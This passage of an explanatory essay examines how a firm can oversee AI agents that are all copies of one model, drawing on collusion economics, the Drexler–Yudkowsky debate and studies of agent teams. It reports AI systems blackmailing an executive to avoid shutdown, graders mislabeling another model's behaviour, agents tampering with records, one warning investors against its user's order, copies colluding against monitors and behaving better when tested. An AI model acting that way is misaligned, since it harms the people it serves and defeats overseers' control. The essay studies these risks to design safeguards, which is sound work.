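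She can't do that for every payment, but shared errors repeat, so sampling can catch them. Suppose she checks one payment in 20, chosen at random, and a blind spot common to all the copies has let through 100 bad payments of the same kind. The chance that her sample includes none of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. She will almost certainly find one, provided that she can recognize it, and can then search for the rest. She has only a 5 percent chance of sampling a bad payment that occurs once, so sampling suits frequent errors that the firm can tolerate finding late. A payment large enough to ruin the firm needs her review before the money leaves. She should also keep the agents from influencing the choice of sample, in case copies deliberately cooperate to hide something.

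## What replaces personal accountability and separate loyalties?

Shared blind spots make copies of a model poor checks on one another even when every copy is trying to do its job. Deliberate cooperation against the firm would be worse. Among people, ordinary circumstances discourage it. Ben has a mortgage, so he fears losing his job, and he doesn't especially want Asha to be rich. If Asha wants him to approve a fake invoice, she has to ask without knowing whether he will agree or report her to the finance manager. The wholesaler got these safeguards by hiring separate people and didn't have to design them.

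### Why side deals are expensive

The economist Jean Tirole published a standard analysis of such deals in 1986. An earlier version, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), describes a factory where an engineer inspects a sample of a worker's parts and reports how many are faulty, because the owner can't judge the parts in time. If the owner pays the engineer the same wage whatever he reports, the engineer has no reason to lie, and the owner can dock the worker's pay for bad parts. But then the worker has a reason to offer the engineer a favor for reporting fewer of them, and both could be better off if the favor is a smaller loss to the worker than the docked pay. In Tirole's simplest case, where the owner has no other information about quality, the engineer becomes useless, and the owner would do better without one.

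Such deals take some trouble to make, though. Money leaves evidence, so people mostly exchange favors instead. Workers may spare their foreman a strike, and defense contractors give jobs to officials they have dealt with. No court will enforce the bargain, so it depends on long acquaintance, a sense of honor or reluctance to hurt a person seen every day.

A rough inequality, much simpler than Tirole's model, puts these costs together. Write g for what the worker saves if the engineer hides the faults, v for what a favor costing the worker one dollar is worth to the engineer, q for the chance that the owner finds out, and L for what the engineer would then lose. Leaving aside the worker's own risk, a deal can benefit both of them only if

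v·g > q·L.

If the faults would cost the worker $1,000, each dollar of favors is worth 50 cents to the engineer, and concealing the faults gives the engineer a 5 percent chance of losing a job worth $40,000 to him, then he can gain at most $500 by concealing them. His expected loss is $2,000, so he will probably report the faults.

Managers can change either side of the inequality. Tirole suggests that this is one reason organizations rotate supervisors and hire outside consultants, who don't stay long enough to build up favors. It may also partly explain why bureaucracies are rigid, since a foreman bound by strict rules has little discretion to trade for favors. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a deal made in advance, in which the worker rewards the supervisor for not monitoring at all.

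Asha takes a further risk by proposing a deal. If she thinks Ben and Carla are each 30 percent likely to report her, then asking both gives her a 51 percent chance of being reported. These deterrents don't stop everyone, since nearly half of the frauds in the ACFE's survey involved more than one person.

### What would two copies have to lose?

The wholesaler cannot fine or imprison a copy of a model. It can shut the copy down, but it would have erased the copy's context at the end of the job anyway. Developers penalize bad conduct in training, which somewhat resembles punishment, but training changes how later copies tend to behave, whereas the threat of dismissal deters a tempted employee who expects to be caught. Some models behave better when they recognize a test, so the prospect of inspection may affect them too, but this gives little reason to trust what they do unobserved.

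The other side of the inequality also changes. Two copies that want the same outcome don't need to pay each other for it, so the firm has no bribe to trace. Rotating supervisors doesn't help if the replacement has the same weights. Proposing a deal is also less risky, because a copy can roughly predict another's response by considering its own. If the copies all decide alike, asking two of them is no riskier than asking one.

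All of this assumes that the copies share a goal that matters more to them than their assignments. Having the same weights doesn't guarantee that they do, so collusion would be easy but not necessarily likely. The approval agent, for example, is instructed to find bad invoices and will usually try to find them, even when another copy submitted them.

Some evidence suggests that shared values can distort a model's reports without any side payment. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026) that AI graders sometimes knowingly mislabeled another model's behavior to protect values they shared with it. The owner in Tirole's factory would have the same problem with an engineer who simply thought the worker deserved full pay.

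A firm can still hold people accountable. Microsoft advises naming a human owner for each agent, which gives the firm someone who can lose her job. This restores some deterrence, but only for failures she could reasonably have prevented. If one manager owns 50 agents and sees only a weekly summary of their work, she can't prevent most of their failures, so making her accountable doesn't give the firm much protection.

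### Drexler and Yudkowsky on collusion

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks people can prevent collusion even among AI systems far more capable than themselves. He made the argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and restated it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He would use many systems with different training, information and tasks instead of one all-purpose system. Some would propose plans, and others would compete to find faults in them. People would choose a plan, and specialized agents would carry it out in small steps while other systems monitored the work. Since any one critic might expose a deception, a conspiracy would have to include all of them.

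Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six that make it harder. The last column of the table applies them to the wholesaler's accounts office.

| Easier | Harder | Four agents running on one model |
|---|---|---|
| Few parties | Many parties | Four accounts, but perhaps only one party |
| Partial collusion is enough | One refusal ruins the plan | A payment needs several steps, so one refusal can stop it |
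| Similar histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Same training, different instructions |
| Free communication | A few narrow channels | The firm decides which agents can exchange messages |
| Repeated dealings, visible actions | One-off decisions, little visibility | The firm can start a fresh copy for each invoice |
| Everyone knows the circumstances | The parties lack this knowledge | A copy may know how such offices usually work, but not this one |

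The firm can arrange most of these conditions to its advantage, but it can't give copies of one model different histories. Drexler accepts that builders must sometimes treat several copies as a single source of information. He also expects engineers to adopt many of the safer conditions for the ordinary reason that competing proposals and independent critics tend to produce better answers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, thinks such arrangements would fail with systems much smarter than people. If twenty such systems would all do better by cooperating than by informing on one another, he considers it hubris for their less intelligent designers to expect them not to cooperate. Even with different goals, each could gain from a deal to push people aside and divide what was left, unless their goals were exactly opposed. Each could predict how the others reason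 and cooperate with those likely to reciprocate, so they wouldn't need blind trust. He thinks people could not join this bargain because they can't predict the systems well enough.

History offers some support for this. European empires fought one another for centuries, yet repeatedly agreed on how to divide other people's land. Critics reply that AI systems with unrelated goals have no more reason to side with one another than with people. If even a few of the twenty systems were partly on humanity's side, they might join with people against the rest.

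Much of the disagreement is about what weak or limited systems could accomplish. Yudkowsky accepts that people might keep relatively weak systems from cooperating, but doubts that these could do enough to protect the world before somebody built stronger ones. He also thinks that having AIs catch one another's deceptions is dangerous, because it requires them to think about deception. Drexler answers that systems with limited tasks could still be excellent at engineering design, planning and testing defenses, and that people could use them to prepare for more dangerous systems.

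Drexler and Yudkowsky also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Drexler claims *some* workable arrangement exists, so an example of one that fails doesn't refute him. He thinks dismissing the whole approach would take something like a theorem. Yudkowsky grants that some possible set of superintelligent systems would not collude, but doubts that current training methods would find it. One intermediate position is to find Drexler persuasive about large, carefully designed groups but still expect two very capable systems with few constraints to collude.

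Nobody can yet test the claim about systems much smarter than people. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) reports an argument closer to Drexler's view, that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible and that varied AI systems could balance and correct one another. Drexler's list is probably more useful for a firm using today's models, because the firm can change the things on it. But neither man's reasoning favors having one model check itself. Drexler's case depends on variety, and Yudkowsky's depends on systems predicting one another, which should be especially easy for copies.

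### A legitimate way out

Organizations use more than fear to keep insiders honest. Many have a grievance procedure or a hotline, so that an employee under pressure can do something other than steal files. Wiser Human tested this idea on AI models in *Adapting Insider Risk mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*.

The test used a scenario from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a set of stress tests from 2025. A model with access to a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down. It also learns that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. The threat of losing their position keeps many employees honest, but in this scenario it is the model's motive for misconduct.

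Wiser Human gave models compliance notices like those companies send their staff, and an escalation channel for reporting problems. It ran 66,600 samples on ten models, and the best-performing measure cut the average blackmail rate from 38.7 percent to 0.85 percent without retraining.

This is a large effect for a measure that takes so little effort, and it appeared across models from different developers. But it comes from one artificial scenario, in which the model has an obvious grievance and the channel offers an obvious alternative. A model might also treat a compliance notice as a sign of a test. An agent trying to steal money rather than avoid a shutdown would have little use for a place to report its problem. A blackmail rate of 0.85 percent is also still high if the situation comes up often.

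Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, so newer models may have a much lower baseline rate of blackmail. When Anthropic published the tests, it knew of no such behavior in real use. Since then, an autonomous agent has published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains the programming library matplotlib, trying to change his mind after he rejected its code. Nobody knows whether an escalation channel would have prevented this, but organizations create such channels for this kind of dispute.

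### When safety is nobody's job

An escalation channel works only if someone notices a problem and has a reason to report it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied teams in which this often didn't happen, although every agent ran on the same model and none had an adversarial role.

In one task, Claude models had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95 percent of cases and kept the average cost at or below $1,000. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 people. Even a program that treated nobody else would cost

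(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient.

The researchers compared the compromise that a single agent chose with the one that emerged from a team of one manager and eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so stronger models don't consistently make worse teams.

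Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others who are present. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program. When they saw that it would harm patients, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to ignore the harm or leave it to another agent. To measure this effect, the researchers compared runs statistically before and after accounting for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The table shows each arrangement's advantage over an ordinary team, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught, across the models.

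| Arrangement | Advantage | Advantage after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, whom the manager made responsible for the whole system's safety and allowed to change any file. The document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, seems to have helped differently, by making each programmer more cautious. Only the combination worked reliably across models. The advantage of the group chat could have been chance, and having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. Nor did telling all eight that they were personally responsible, or requiring them to take concerns to the manager. (That last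 failure doesn't contradict Wiser Human's result, since an agent that never tests the program has nothing to report.)

The explanation is weaker for the news task, where these behaviors consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one of the five models. The study also covers only Claude models and assumes that the single agent's compromise is the right one. Still, it shows a drawback of role-scoped trust. The agents stayed within their narrow roles, roughly as a firm would want, but none of those roles covered the patients' safety.

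The remedy conflicts with least privilege, because an agent allowed to change any file can do more damage than one confined to a module. The wholesaler could instead let its safety lead read everything and stop a payment, but change nothing. That seems a sensible compromise, though Srinivasan and colleagues did not test it.

### One model in place of many people

Staying in role is also dangerous when the person giving the orders is the one doing wrong. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that leaders of large organizations have always depended on many people who can refuse. A president who wants to stay in office illegally needs soldiers to control the streets and officials to run the ministries, and any of them may refuse, warn someone or work slowly. If AI systems could do all these jobs and obeyed one leader, he would no longer need their cooperation.

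Even moderate reluctance to follow illegal orders protects an organization when enough people share it. If 50 employees each have a 5 percent chance of refusing an illegal order, and they decide independently, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one will refuse. If 50 copies of a model all decide alike, and the model has a 5 percent chance of refusing, the chance that any copy refuses is still 5 percent.

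Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose, among other measures, shared authority over a model's instructions, so that no single leader can direct the whole AI workforce. This applies a form of two-person control to whoever controls the agents. It has to cover training as well, because a leader who can retrain the model can remove its objections. They also worry that someone could build secret loyalties into a model. Testers may miss these, just as they would miss a model that misbehaves only after a certain phrase.

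Another response is to train models to refuse unlawful orders. Uniformity could be an advantage here. A leader can replace reluctant officers until he finds willing ones, but if a model refuses an order, every other copy of it will probably refuse too.

Current models don't refuse consistently. Lynch and colleagues put agents on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. They ran the scenario 20 times with each of 13 models. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records to hide evidence in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 did so in 13, and Opus 4.8 did so in one. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produce failures and tuned this one on only a few models, so the figures aren't a ranking.

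In another run, GPT-5.5 warned the investors from the founder's own laptop after he had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues think the agent should only have declined to help further, since a model that is wrong about its user's guilt could do irreversible harm. Refusal is the safer rule for the wholesaler too. If the agent refuses to falsify the ledger, the owner can still look for another way to do it, but the firm can't undo a report to the tax office that was based on a misunderstanding.

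A would-be dictator has his own reason to hesitate before relying on AI to seize power. As one participant in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out, he would have to trust the AI, and he couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. If the model turned out to have aims of its own, he would have removed the people best placed to stop it.

### Dismissing a model

When Ben approves fake invoices, the firm dismisses him, and Carla and Dmitri keep working. When the approval agent does it, the firm can cancel its credentials within minutes but still has to find out how far the fault extends.

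| Where the fault lies | What else may have it | What to suspend |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | Other agents with the same instructions | That role |
| A tool or permission | Any agent with the same access | That access |
| Saved notes or documents | Any copy that loads them | The notes or documents |
| The weights | Every copy in every role | Possibly the model |

The firm can investigate this mistake more thoroughly than it could investigate Ben. It can give the same invoice to fresh copies, first with the old instructions and then with new ones, and see when the mistake recurs. If it disappears with the new instructions, the firm may need to correct only one role. But a fault that appears once in 47,000 trials might not recur during the investigation, so the firm couldn't rule out the weights as the cause.

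Airlines faced a similar problem in March 2019, when regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes. The fault was in the design, so airlines had to stop flying aircraft that had never had an accident. The American grounding lasted about 20 months. Airlines had other types of aircraft, but a wholesaler that suspends its only model loses at once its approver, the auditor that would have reviewed the approver's past decisions, and the programmer that would have repaired the payment software.

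This makes removal a weaker safeguard than it is for people. A manager who would dismiss Ben the same day may keep a model they distrust running until the end of the month because the suppliers need paying. Going back to the previous version is quick, but that version may have the same fault if the developer built the new one from it. Retraining may remove the fault, or it may leave it in place for some kinds of work, as with the model that learned to behave well only in chats.

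The firm can prepare by vetting another developer's model for each role and by having people pay some suppliers by hand every month so that they remember how. Both precautions cost money even when nothing goes wrong, so a firm that adopted AI to save on staff will be tempted to drop them.
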